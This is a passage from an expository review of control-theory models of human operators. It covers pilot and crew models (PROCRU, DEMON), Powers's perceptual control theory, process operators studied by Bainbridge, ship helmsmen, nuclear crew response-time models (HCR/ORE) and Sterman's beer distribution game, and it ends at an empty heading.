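*A Directory of Human Performance Models for System Design* (McMillan, Beevis and colleagues, 1991), a NATO survey of 54 models, describes a later version by Stein and Wewerinke that handled both kinds of judgement. This version assumed a constant human delay of 0.2 seconds, but an analyst can leave out the predictor if detecting a failure takes much longer than that. The delay that limited McRuer's pilots then has no effect on the result, and there is no crossover frequency because nobody is moving a stick. The remaining part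 is a method of weighing evidence, which engineers had used in a model of steering but which works just as well without it.

Detecting a failure is also only part of dealing with it. According to a summary by MITRE, a US research organisation, a paper by Curry and Gai separated detection from identification and corrective action, with errors possible at any stage when the operator's mental model does not match reality. *An experimental analysis of human monitoring behavior in multivariable failure detection tasks* describes an experiment in which people had to notice and diagnose failures. The failures were steady drifts, single or correlated, and the researchers varied how much people knew beforehand about which type to expect. The crew at Three Mile Island had no short list of possible failures. They knew that something was wrong, and an estimator built on their understanding of the plant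 would have produced large residuals without showing what that understanding lacked.

### PROCRU and its relatives

In the early 1980s Pattipati, Kleinman and Ephrath used the same kind of estimator to model how people choose between tasks. Their subjects watched up to five bars move across a screen at different speeds. Each bar was a task worth one to three points, and it needed one to five seconds of work before it vanished at the far edge. The model estimated how much time each task required and how much was left, and it included some randomness in the choice because people are not perfectly consistent. McMillan and colleagues call the model quite accurate in the laboratory, the only place anyone had applied it. The tasks in the experiment did not affect one another, whereas tasks at work usually do.

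A model called DEMON moved further from manual tracking. It represents an operator who watches several remotely piloted aircraft and decides which to look at and which to redirect. Its developers, Muralidharan and Baron, found that they could neglect the operator's noise, delay and response bandwidth, the limits that experimenters had measured in tracking tasks, because the five-second wait for a new display and the errors in the sensors mattered more. The model predicted that one person could keep four aircraft within tolerance, that errors could exceed tolerance with five or six, and that a critical point lay at around seven. This agrees with findings on air traffic controllers, but it comes from a simulation and depends on the error sizes, thresholds and costs that the developers entered.

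Around 1980, Sheldon Baron and colleagues extended DEMON to an airline crew approaching a runway. Their model, PROCRU (the Procedure-Oriented Crew Model), simulates the aircraft, the air traffic controller and, in detail, the pilot who is flying and the one who is not. Each pilot has a set of procedures, and each procedure has a condition that makes it eligible, a formula for how urgent it is, and instructions that include a time for each discrete action. The program checks which conditions appear to hold, calculates the expected gain from each eligible procedure, and runs the one with the highest. Because the simulated pilot judges the conditions from an estimate of the aircraft's state, a wrong estimate can make the pilot start a procedure too early or fail to start it.

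When the selected procedure is to hold the aircraft on its path, PROCRU runs a continuous control model of the kind that engineers had already tested on pilots. The rest of the time it follows rules that link situations to actions. The tracking model is therefore one component, used for the part of the job that is still tracking. In this respect PROCRU is closer to what Rasmussen asked for than to what he doubted, because it has different models for different kinds of behaviour and a scheme for choosing between them.

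The developers had to write the procedures, conditions, urgency formulas and times themselves. With so many parts, success in one is weak evidence for the whole, and *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling* lists the integrated model's lack of experimental validation as its main weakness. The best evidence is a Dutch study, Visser's (1987) *PROCRU simulation results compared with Metro II in-flight ILS approach data*, which compared the model with real approaches by a research aircraft and found acceptable accuracy for the flight path and the timing of events. The study also revealed weaknesses in the program, and the flights came from another project that was not designed to test PROCRU. Milgram and Vanderwijngaart, in *Multi-crew Model Analytic Assessment of Landing Performance and Decision-making Demands*, applied the model more than they tested it. They ran it on two realistic flight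 scenarios and suggested that its expected-gain calculations could measure how heavily decisions load a crew.

Landing an airliner suits this approach because the goals are clear and the manuals prescribe much of the work. Baron and colleagues proposed a similar model for operators of nuclear plants in 1982. The general design includes a situation assessor, which compares symptoms with an ordered list of situations in memory. Such a model could represent a crew that picks the wrong procedure from the list. To represent Faust's crew, who needed a procedure that nobody had written, the modeller would first have to add the missing situation.

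Other researchers modelled rules without starting from control theory. A program called MURRAY operated a simulated network that served customers and had breakdowns, and its developers compared it with human operators action by action. MURRAY served more customers than any of the operators, but ranked eighth in the share of failures it repaired. The operators were better at improvising a search for the fault.

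In 1991 McMillan and colleagues found some form of validation for only 26 of their 54 models, usually one or two limited comparisons. They found no reliable or validated models of planning and decision-making. A teaching slide from TU Delft lists the crossover and optimal control models beside skill-based behaviour, PROCRU beside rule-based behaviour, and two question marks beside knowledge-based behaviour. Later work on landing, published in a NASA collection, includes models built on cognitive architectures such as ACT-R, a general framework for simulating thought, so at least some researchers looked outside control theory for a way to model knowledge-based behaviour.

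### Powers's hierarchy of loops

William Powers, an American engineer and theorist, gave a more ambitious answer in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He held that feedback explains behaviour at every level, if one identifies the right variable. People act to keep their perceptions at chosen values. A loop controls something abstract by setting targets for the loops below it, and only the lowest loops move muscles. A driver who wants to be considerate leaves more room for the car ahead. That changes the speed they try to hold, which changes how hard they press the pedal. Powers proposed nine levels, from the intensity of a sensation up to principles and what he called system concepts, such as a person's idea of who they are.

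A single loop in its simplest form, with no delay, shows why he found feedback so powerful. Let the perception p be the sum of the person's output o and a disturbance d, and let the output be a gain G times the gap between the target r and the perception:

p = o + d and o = G(r − p), so p = (G · r + d) / (1 + G)

With a gain of 50, the perception reflects 98 per cent of the target and only 2 per cent of the disturbance. The output is close to r − d, a mirror image of the disturbance. In tracking demonstrations, Powers and the psychologist Richard Marken showed that the hand's movements mirror an invisible disturbance almost perfectly, while their correlation with the cursor on the screen is close to zero. An observer who compared only what people saw with what they did would therefore miss the loop.

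Powers turned this into a test for identifying what someone is controlling. The researcher guesses at a variable, disturbs it gently, and checks whether the person cancels the effect. If the variable moves as much as it would have without the person, the guess was wrong. This is an advance on asking whether a linear equation fits, because it requires no assumption about how the person produces the correction, and it would work for a manager's cash reserve as well as for a dot.

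There is much less evidence for the upper levels of the hierarchy than for the lower ones. Tracking experiments support the lower loops, though other control models also do well there. Powers arrived at the upper levels largely by examining his own experience, and he treated the list as provisional. A working model of a higher loop requires choosing its perception, target and gain. Without those choices, the claim that a person controls a principle does not predict what they will do on a particular occasion.

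Powers could easily describe the Three Mile Island crew as controlling a perception of "too much water", and doing it well. He explained how people acquire a better perception through reorganisation, which makes random changes to the control loops while basic needs are unmet and stops when things improve. He compared it to the way bacteria tumble in a new direction when they stop finding food. This may be the right account of slow learning, but it is close to the blind search that Rasmussen thought too inefficient in an emergency. An operator who reasons that steam may be pushing up the water level is doing something more directed than random change.

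Powers therefore defends the idea of feedback and adds a good way to look for it, but his argument doesn't support the quasi-linear model. His equation above has no delay or crossover frequency, and the mirror image appears whenever the gain is high, whatever is inside the controller.

### Control theory as a common language

Richard Jagacinski and John Flach claimed less in their textbook *Control Theory for Humans* (2003). They present control theory as describing what information a person should attend to, and what influence they should exert, to reach a goal in a system that changes over time. Most of their examples involve manual control, such as moving a cursor or driving a car. They also cover adaptive, fuzzy and learning controllers, and perception and decision-making in changing conditions.

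Experiments support many of the individual models in the book, but no experiment could refute the language itself. For each new problem, the analyst has to decide what the state is, which parts of it the person can observe, and how quickly the person's actions take effect. Those decisions can still be informative. Control theorists call a system observable if its state can be worked out from its outputs. At Three Mile Island, a high pressurizer level alone could mean either that the cooling system was full or that it was boiling and losing water. Combined with the low pressure, it pointed towards a leak. On this analysis, the problem lay partly in the instruments and partly in how the crew combined their readings, and no equation for the crew's behavior is needed to show this.

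Flach has since combined this language with Rasmussen's levels. He describes acting, planning and setting general standards as loops that each respond to their own range of frequencies, from sudden events to slow trends, and that all get feedback directly from the world. He calls the comparison with frequency filters a loose analogy, not to be taken too literally or quantitatively. His caution is sensible because, although a planner who cannot react to a sudden surprise has a "low bandwidth" in this sense, nobody has measured that bandwidth by applying a sum of sine waves to the planner and finding the frequency at which the gain falls to one.

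### Do people only reduce errors?

Psychologists who study motivation at work had a similar dispute, though it was more about Powers's kind of feedback than McRuer's equation. Decades of research had shown that people usually perform better when given specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. Some theorists explained this with negative feedback, in which a person notices a gap between goal and performance and works to close it.

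Edwin Locke, one of the founders of goal-setting research, objected to control theory in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory* (1991). He argued that if people merely wanted to remove discrepancies between their goals and their performance, they could lower or abandon their goals. Closing the gap is a consequence of pursuing something they value, and does not explain why they value it. He also complained that control theorists repaired their theory by importing ideas from other theories, until little of the original remained.

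Albert Bandura and Locke argued the point further in *Negative Self-Efficacy and Goal Effects Revisited* (2003). People who reach a target often set a higher one, and so create a discrepancy where none existed. A thermostat does not raise its own setting when the room reaches the set temperature. Bandura and Locke accepted that feedback helps people reach a goal once they have set it, but they attributed the setting of goals to foresight and self-efficacy (people's belief in their own abilities) rather than to feedback.

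The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver replied that a higher loop can set the target for a lower one. Suppose a saleswoman meets her target of 100 units a month but wants an income that would take 200. If each month she raises her target by a tenth of the remaining gap, and meets it, her targets run 110, 119, 127 and so on towards 200. Each time she raises her target, she creates a discrepancy between it and her current sales, and by meeting it she reduces the discrepancy between her income and the income she wants. Charles Scherbaum and Vancouver later tested a computational model of this kind in *If We Produce Discrepancies, Then How?* (2010), and concluded that negative feedback can account for people raising their own goals.

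People do raise their targets, which rules out a single loop with a fixed set point but does not refute negative feedback. It does not support the tracking model either. In Bandura and Locke's account, people act on a forecast of what they could achieve. This is feedforward, which control theory in general can accommodate but compensatory tracking experiments are designed to prevent.

The two sides also disagreed about confidence. If effort depends on the gap a person perceives, someone who feels sure of success may try less hard. Vancouver and colleagues tested this in 2002 with students playing an analytic game. In one study of 87 students, the researchers raised the self-efficacy of about half, who then did worse on the next round. In another, more confident players made more logical errors. Bandura and Locke answered with nine meta-analyses in which self-efficacy went with better performance.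 Both findings can be true, because much of that evidence compares different people, and capable people have good reason to be confident. It doesn't show what happens when the same person becomes more confident from one round to the next. Vancouver's results make it plausible that people try less hard when they think they are close to the goal, at least in a short laboratory game, but the results don't provide a gain or a delay that would apply to a sales office.

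The larger problem with Vancouver's reply is that the saleswoman's income target also needs an explanation. A theorist can always place another loop above it, and a theory that allows a new loop for every result that doesn't fit is hard to refute. Powers's test could check whether she is controlling her income. If she is, an unexpected inheritance that pays her a monthly sum should lead her to lower her sales target. If she raises her targets because she enjoys getting better at the job, the inheritance should make little difference to them.

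## Operators of slow industrial processes

A process operator has more in common with McRuer's pilots than a saleswoman does, because the operator also reads instruments and moves controls to keep a physical quantity near a target. But the process may take minutes to respond, so a 0.3-second reaction time and the speed of the hand hardly affect the result. If the tracking equation describes how people decide as well as how they move, it should fit these operators.

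Most processes that people supervise are slow. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, suggests that designers may have sensed that people cannot control fast ones, and so either let processes run slowly or automated them. If so, operators' ability to cope with slow plants is poor evidence that they could cope with faster ones.

### Five furnaces and a half-hourly limit

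*Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974), one of the most detailed studies of such work, examined how people share electricity among five steel-melting furnaces. The electricity board set a limit for each half-hour, equivalent to 50 megawatts, and charged heavy penalties for exceeding it. Using less than the limit meant making less steel.

Each furnace had a cycle of about five hours, and the furnaces were usually at different stages. Some stages needed a lot of power, some needed between a sixth and a third as much, and some needed none. Another worker decided when the stages changed. The power controller could only set a furnace to 0, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of what its current stage required, and at some stages reducing the power harmed the steel.

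The operator had two displays that would have allowed compensatory tracking, since holding them at a fixed value would have kept the half-hour's total correct. But this would often have been a poor way to do the job. Suppose the target is an average of 50 megawatts, and the furnaces draw 60 for the first 15 minutes. Then a furnace that has been using 20 megawatts finishes its stage and switches off. The average for the half-hour will be 50, so the operator need not do anything. An operator who corrected the error at the ten-minute mark would calculate that only 45 megawatts were available for the remaining 20 minutes, cut 15 megawatts from the furnaces, and have to restore power five minutes later.

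Experienced operators and university students both ran a computer simulation of the melting shop. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, too few to infer much about their decisions from correlations between displays and actions. The two groups also performed similarly on measures of control. Bainbridge therefore asked them to think aloud, divided the transcripts into phrases, and looked for sequences that recurred with different furnaces. About a dozen small routines accounted for most of the phrases.

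These formed two main routines. When power use was within acceptable limits, the operator reviewed the furnaces, noting what stage each was in and what would come next. If the next stage would change a furnace's power use significantly, the operator predicted the effect on the total and, if necessary, chose an action to take when the change came. Afterward, the operator might chat with the experimenter while monitoring the power displays.

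When power use was outside the limits, the operator switched to choosing an action, first checking whether a coming stage change would correct the error without intervention. If it would not, the operator went through a set of priorities to decide which furnace to cut.

During the review and the choice of action, operators checked the power displays only at the end of each step, and then either carried on or switched routines. Sometimes a large change occurred in the middle of a step, and the operator mentioned it only afterwards, as though they had just noticed it. The time between an error and a response therefore depended partly on what the operator was thinking about.

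Inexperienced people used the same two routines but at first worked entirely by feedback, cutting power when they saw an error. They also reviewed the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced operators grouped those at the same stage. The best operators could calculate how many kilowatt-hours a future stage change would save.

Prediction could also lead to errors. An operator might plan a cut for the next stage change and still make it after a stage change in another furnace had made it unnecessary. In the power records alone, the cut would look like an inexplicable mistake or part of the remnant, but the transcripts could show that the operator was following an outdated plan.

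### How much of the job an equation covers

Bainbridge allowed that models from fast tracking tasks might suit one part of the operators' work, deciding how large a change to make. Her operators explained in some detail how they identified the state of the furnaces, but for the size of a change they usually gave only the answer. Researchers had found the same in other slow processes. The operators might have been putting a value into something like an equation, or looking up the answer in a remembered table. On other occasions, they worked out the effects of possible actions and chose one that would do what they wanted.

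She rejected equations and simple tables as models of the whole task. Choosing the size of a correction was a small part of the operator's activity, and most of the rest was keeping up with five furnaces and anticipating events. She proposed a model of routines that share remembered information, with rules for switching between them.

Her evidence has weaknesses. People cannot report everything they think, and they may not mention decisions that have become habitual. Operators rarely described their overall strategy, so she had to find the rules for switching between routines by trial and error, using the same transcripts that the rules were meant to explain. Predicting the order of activities in a new transcript would have been a stronger test.

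Experienced operators and students performed similarly on measures of control, which is also hard to interpret. Forecasting may have improved the results very little in this simulation. Equally, the measures may have been too crude to distinguish a cut made in response to an error from one planned ten minutes earlier. In either case, an equation fitted to the control records would have missed the main difference that the transcripts revealed.

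The furnaces responded at once to a change in power, so the study could not show how people handle a process that responds slowly to its controls.

### Learning to wait for a response

In the early 1960s at Oxford, Ted Crossman and John Cooke asked people to bring the temperature of a water bath to a target and hold it there. Beginners turned the heat up, saw little change, and turned it up again, so the temperature later overshot the target. With practice, people made fewer adjustments and relied more on feedforward. Cooke's think-aloud records suggest that they used a mental model of the process to predict the temperature.

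Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes several studies in which process operators had to move a plant to a new level. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible and the output moved smoothly to its target, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate. She adds that people's gain and timing become less precise without practice. An experienced operator who has spent months watching an automatic controller may therefore make the output oscillate, as a beginner would, after taking over.

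Errors are hard to correct when a process responds slowly. At one paper mill, a change at the start of the process reached the finished paper four minutes later and 50 yards away. If an operator corrected continuously from the finished paper, the tracking model's stability limit, ωc · τ < π/2, could apply with a delay τ of four minutes. To keep the process stable, the operator would have to correct less than about 39 per cent of the current error per minute. At that limit, the error would oscillate with a period of 16 minutes. The operator's own delay of 0.3 seconds would add about a tenth of one per cent to the four-minute delay.

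The arithmetic of the tracking model also applies to a paper mill operator, but almost all of the delay is in the mill, not the operator. An operator who knows the mill can avoid much of the problem this delay causes. If one turn of a valve adds 2 grams per square metre and the paper is 6 grams too light, the operator can make three turns and wait four minutes for the result. A beginner who doesn't know the effect of a turn has to learn it by watching how the error changes.

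Some researchers looked for equations to describe these operators. Attwood (1969), in *The interaction between human and automatic control*, studied how papermakers controlled basis weight, the weight of a sheet for a given area, at a time when engineers were trying to establish transfer functions for human operators. A transfer function is an equation relating a linear system's output to its input. Cooke and his colleague John Beishon instead suggested tables that match each state of the process with an action. Beishon also found that a baker in charge of several continuous ovens kept a mental list of events and jobs for the next half-hour to an hour, which a table based only on the current error would leave out.

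### Helmsmen of large ships

The best evidence that the tracking model extends to slow systems comes from ship steering. A large ship responds slowly to its rudder, and naval engineers wanted to know which designs a helmsman could keep on course. Veldhuyzen (1977), in *Modelling the human operator of slowly responding systems using linear models*, concluded that describing functions are useful for analysing a helmsman's behaviour and that the crossover model applies to such slow systems.

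The numbers from aircraft do not carry over to slow processes. If a helmsman and ship have a crossover frequency of 0.05 radians per second, or about one cycle every two minutes, a human delay of 0.3 seconds adds less than one degree of lag. The helmsman may still adjust to the ship so that the two together behave like an integrator, but reaction time no longer determines how strongly the helmsman can correct errors.

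*Ship Manoeuvring Under Human Control* (Veldhuyzen, 1976) presents two models of the helmsman. A linear model with a gain, a lag and a lead is enough for calm water. The lead term responds to how fast the heading is changing. The second model is nonlinear and covers both calm and disturbed water. In this model, the helmsman uses a simple equation for the ship to predict where it will head, then chooses a rudder movement based on that prediction.

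A standard equation of this type shows what the helmsman has to know:

T · dr/dt + r = K · δ

Here r is the rate of turn, δ is the rudder angle, K is the strength of the rudder's effect, and T is the time the ship takes to respond. If T is 60 seconds and the ship is turning at 0.3 degrees per second, it will turn another 18 degrees after the helmsman centres the rudder. A helmsman who centred the rudder only once the ship pointed the right way would overshoot by that amount.

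A helmsman can avoid this by predicting the ship's path or by reacting to its rate of turn, as in the linear model. In calm water the two methods may produce almost the same rudder movements, so both models can fit them. In waves the movements differ. A wave that swings the bow one degree each way every eight seconds produces a rate of turn of up to 0.8 degrees per second. A helmsman who mistook this for the ship's own turning would expect the ship to turn another 47 degrees. The nonlinear model therefore includes an estimator that separates the ship's real heading from the effect of the waves.

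The support for the nonlinear model is not decisive. In *Hybrid simulation of a nonlinear helmsman model*, Zegwaard and Veldhuyzen (1978) simulated the ship and helmsman together and verified that the model could describe a helmsman's behaviour in smooth water. But the linear model already works in smooth water, so this result gives little reason to prefer the more complicated one.

The helmsman's job is slower than the laboratory task but otherwise mostly similar. The helmsman has one heading to hold, the compass shows the error continuously, and the ship's response is fairly constant. The furnace operator had several processes to follow and could often foresee the next disturbance. The tracking equation can therefore work for slow processes, but it fails when people have to decide which process needs attention or can act on something they know is about to happen.

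### Optimal control without the human delay

In their 1978 doctoral thesis at Delft, J. J. Kok and R. A. van Wijk tested whether the optimal control model could describe operators of slow and complex systems. Stassen's *On the Modeling of Manual Control Tasks* explains that their method was an advance because researchers usually checked the model by comparing the frequencies in its inputs and outputs with those in a person's, and more than one set of parameters could give the same match. Kok and van Wijk instead used the recorded signals and an equation for the process to estimate the model's filter, predictor and control law directly. From these, they could infer the person's delay, observation noise and apparent goals.

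Suppose an operator's control sets how fast a temperature changes, and the operator wants to keep both the temperature error x and the control movements u small. If q and r are the weights on these two aims, the rule that minimises the total of q · x² + r · u² over time is to correct in proportion to the error, with a gain of √(q/r). An operator who corrects at a rate of half the error per minute behaves as if r were four times q, in those units. Only this ratio can be inferred from the records, and any positive gain is optimal for some ratio. Calling the operator "optimal" therefore means very little without independent knowledge of what the operator was trying to achieve. In more complicated processes, some forms of behaviour are not optimal for any weights, but the weights that fit the rest are still not unique.

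For slow processes, Kok and Stassen developed a version called the Observer Controller Decision Model. They assumed they could ignore the human delay, the prediction that compensates for it, and muscle dynamics. They also added a part that makes decisions. Stassen judged the results satisfactory "to a certain extent", and only while conditions were stationary.

This is evidence that control theory has something to offer beyond manual tracking. When a process is running normally, an operator can behave like an estimator followed by a rule for correcting deviations. But the successful model leaves out the limits that McRuer's group had measured in pilots. It also has many parameters, and Stassen notes that models of supervision usually have to rely on relatively few measurements. An operator who takes nine or ten actions an hour would provide fewer than a hundred in an eight-hour shift.

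Specialists in these models disagreed about how far to extend them. Robert Sutton's account of the discussion in a 1989 workshop volume records the view, close to Rasmussen's, that control theory has limited use for rule- and knowledge-based work.

### Putting times on Rasmussen's levels

Nuclear risk analysts needed numbers for exactly that kind of work. After an accident starts, they have to estimate the chance that the control room crew will respond in time. In 1984 G. W. Hannaman, Anthony Spurgin and Y. D. Lukic proposed the Human Cognitive Reliability model, or HCR, which gave each of Rasmussen's three levels its own response-time curve:

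P(t) = exp(−[(t/T½ − γ)/η]^β)

P(t) is the probability that the crew has not responded by time t, and T½ is the median response time. Dividing t by T½ puts quick and slow tasks on the same scale. The value γ sets the shortest possible response as a fraction of the median, while η and β set the spread and shape of the curve.

| Level of behaviour | γ | η | β | No response at twice the median | No response at three times the median |
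|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 12% | 3.1% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 19% | 8.1% |

If the median response time is five minutes and the crew has ten, the chance of responding too late is about 2 per cent for a skill-based response and 19 per cent for a knowledge-based one. Analysts could also adjust the median, adding 44 per cent for a novice crew and another 44 per cent for a grave emergency, which together roughly doubled it.

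According to the model, if researchers divided each response time by its median, the level of behaviour should determine the shape of the distribution, whatever the plant or the fault. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by US utilities, tested this in the Operator Reliability Experiments by timing crews on full-scale training simulators. *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology* describes software that later automated this kind of data collection.

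The three curves did not hold up. Interim results in 1988 showed that the model's basic hypotheses were only partly valid, and EPRI eventually stopped using Rasmussen's levels to predict response times. It kept the idea of a median and a spread, but replaced the three curves with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve:

P = 1 − Φ(ln(Tw/T½)/σ)

Tw is the time available for diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how much crews differ. In this version, HCR/ORE, σ depends on the type of reactor and on how the crew knows when to act. For pressurised water reactors, the standard values are 0.57 when the crew responds to an alarm or a changed reading, 0.38 when they wait for a reading to pass a set value, and 0.77 when they have to act before a reading reaches a critical value. If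 the median is five minutes and ten minutes are available, the crew's chances of being too late are 11, 3 and 18 per cent respectively.

These probabilities cover nearly the same range as the old ones, but they depend on the cue, so the analyst no longer has to judge what kind of thinking the crew is doing. That judgement was always doubtful, since a crew may work at all three levels within ten minutes. The experiments therefore count against giving each of Rasmussen's levels its own time scale, but they largely do not affect his distinction between signals, signs and symbols.

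HCR/ORE remained in practical use. Kohlhepp (2005), in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments Applied to Analytical Human Reliability*, lists it among the methods in EPRI's software for analysts and notes that these methods rely heavily on engineering judgement because data are scarce. If analysts have to guess the median response time, the formula's precision does not help much.

Researchers have since tried other ways to quantify this work. *Learning Curves in Control Rooms* (Duffey and Saull) models the chance of error as depending on accumulated experience instead of elapsed time. *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model* (He and Söffker, 2023) examines how time pressure and training make people switch between the three levels. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park)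 divides the work into small steps instead of levels and examines how long each type of step takes. This last approach seems more promising for routine procedures than for diagnosis, where nobody knows in advance how many steps there will be.

### What delay means in a control room

Risk analysts often divide a crew's response into diagnosis, when people realise something is wrong and decide what to do, and action, when they do it. In a control room, unlike in a tracking experiment, diagnosis accounts for most of the delay that matters. How long it takes depends on the fault and on what the crew already knows.

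The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, summarised an international study that compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews on a simulator at Halden in Norway. In one part, fourteen crews had to identify and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. In the simpler scenario, only one crew missed the 20-minute limit. In the other, a steam line broke first and the usual radiation signals were missing. Half the crews missed the 25-minute limit in that scenario. The crews had to operate much the same controls in both scenarios, but the second fault was harder to recognise.

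The delay also depends on preparation. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring an automatic system may lack this knowledge when an alarm sounds. They can press a button at once, but they have to check the plant and think before they can make a well-informed decision.

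Using the time operators take to find a fault as the delay τ in the tracking equation gives misleading results. If a crew takes 12 minutes to find a leak, the stability limit would imply that they could not control anything that swings faster than once every 48 minutes. Yet once they have found the leak, they may adjust a valve every few seconds and hold a water level steady. During the 12 minutes they may not be correcting the relevant error at all, in which case there is no feedback loop for the equation to describe.

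The time needed for diagnosis still limits what people can safely supervise. Bainbridge argues that manual shutdown is acceptable if a process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Where a failure develops within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process.

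## People managing simulated stocks, fires and economies

Records from a working plant seldom show how much of an oscillation comes from the process and how much from the operator. Researchers can separate the two by simulating the process, because they know the simulation's equations and choose the disturbances. In a dynamic decision task, a person makes a series of decisions in a simulated system that changes over time, partly because of their earlier decisions. Many of these simulations wait for each decision, so reaction time doesn't matter.

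The usual task is to manage a stock, a quantity that accumulates, like goods in a warehouse. The manager wants to hold the stock near a target but can only change what flows in, and the change often takes effect late. This resembles the tracking task in which the stick sets the dot's speed, because the dot's position accumulates the person's movements as a warehouse accumulates deliveries.

### The beer distribution game

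The best case for transfer comes from a board game that MIT developed to teach management students about economic dynamics. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; final version 1989), Sterman used the game in an experiment on how people decide what to order.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the player below them in the chain and order more from the player above. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there.

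That one step was the only outside disturbance, yet orders and stocks swung widely in every game. The swings grew along the chain. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never ordered more than eight. Economists call this growth in the variation of orders the bullwhip effect. Teams spent an average of $2,028, about ten times what a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have cost.

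Most players did not think they had caused the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a large rise followed by a collapse. Many blamed the customers, and some refused to believe the true figures.

Sterman collected four dozen games from students and executives but kept only the 11 with reliable records, which left 44 players. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings, so the sample overstates how well people played by a little.

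### The ordering rule

Sterman proposed that players start from the orders they expect to receive and adjust for any shortage:

O = max[0, D + α · (S′ − S − β · SL)]

O is the week's order, and D is the demand the player expects, which the player revises as new orders come in. S is the stock, less any beer owed. SL is the supply line, the beer ordered but not yet received. S′ combines the player's targets for the stock and for the part of the supply line they count. α is the fraction of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and it acts as a gain. β is the share of the supply line that the player counts, ranging from 1 if the player remembers every case on order to 0 if the player forgets each order until it arrives.

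On average, the rule accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in a player's orders, and it accounted for less than half for only six of the 44 players. The average α was 0.26 and the average β was 0.34. If all four players had used the same settings, setting both to 1 would have cost the least. Only five players counted more than two thirds of their supply line.

Two factory managers show the difference this makes. The manager on the Grizzly team had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the manager's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory ended up with 69 unwanted cases. The manager on the Suds team had an α of 0.35 and counted the whole supply line. The Suds distributor ordered more erratically than Grizzly's, but the Suds factory's orders varied less than its distributor's.

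*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an earlier test of the same rule, in a simulated economy where one person made investment decisions with full information and no time limit. The rule fitted even better there, explaining 85 per cent of the variance. People also produced large cycles that nothing outside the simulation had caused.

Later experimenters removed some of the uncertainty that might have explained the beer players' poor performance. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told everyone how demand was distributed, but the bullwhip effect remained. It also remained when players could see one another's stocks. Dogan and Sterman kept demand at four cases a week throughout and told everyone so beforehand, but orders still oscillated.

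Players may order extra beer because they don't trust the others to order sensibly, rather than because of forgetting. Croson, Donohue and colleagues tested this possibility, which they called coordination risk. If so, a low β partly reflects what players believe about their partners, and it could change if they played with different partners.

Sterman suggested that the error occurs at the level of a market; he did not think that managers of real firms forget what they have on order. A developer knows about the office block they have started but not about all the others that competitors have begun, so the industry as a whole behaves as if β were low.

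### How an ignored supply line causes an overshoot

Suppose a shop sells and receives 4 cases a week and keeps 12 in stock. Deliveries arrive three weeks after the order. A flood destroys all 12 cases, and the shopkeeper adds half the shortage to each weekly order (α = 0.5). The table compares a shopkeeper who ignores the extra cases already on order with one who subtracts them from the shortage.

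| Week | Stock, supply line ignored | Order | Stock, supply line counted | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 18 | 1 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 21 | 0 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 21 | 0 | 11.6 | 4.0 |

The forgetful shopkeeper orders 21 extra cases to replace 12. The stock reaches its target in week 5, but deliveries keep coming. The shopkeeper then stops ordering for two weeks, and by week 13 the stock has fallen to 6. The other shopkeeper approaches the target without passing it, and could have recovered faster by ordering all 12 missing cases in the first week and none after that. The best α in Sterman's game is so high because players can safely correct the whole gap at once, as long as they remember having done so.

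### What the delay does to the rule

When β is zero, the ordering rule is a weekly version of the tracking equation, with the stock as the integrator. With a three-week delivery time, the swings die out only if α is below about 0.62, and at that limit they repeat every ten weeks. The Grizzly manager's α was 0.65, just above the limit.

For other values of β, let x be the amount by which an order differs from normal and n the delivery time in weeks. If demand is steady and orders never fall to zero, then:

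x(t) = (1 − αβ) · x(t − 1) − α(1 − β) · x(t − n)

A player who counts the whole supply line removes the last term from the equation, and the delivery time with it. Counting a little more than half of the supply line is enough to make the swings die out at any delivery time, provided α is no greater than 1. A pilot in the crossover model cannot do this, because that model's equation contains only the delayed error, not the corrections already on their way. In this respect the ordering rule is closer to the optimal control model, which includes a predictor.

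With Sterman's average weights, a single player facing a reliable supplier would be stable at delivery times of up to about 14 weeks, so the average player was not ordering too aggressively for the delay set by the game's rules. Part of the instability came from the supply chain, because large orders emptied the suppliers' shelves, which lengthened the delay for everyone below them, and each player passed a bigger swing in orders up to the next.

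*Behavioral causes of the bullwhip effect* (Udenio and colleagues, 2017) gives a much fuller analysis of this kind, using linear control theory and separate corrections for the stock and the supply line. It identifies the exact combinations of these corrections that keep orders stable, and a set that keeps them stable whatever the delivery time. It also finds that the effect of a bias depends on the pattern of demand and on the manager's other biases, so no single setting is best for every firm. These results assume that managers use such a rule, which experiments like Sterman's can test.

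### Do people adapt their gain?

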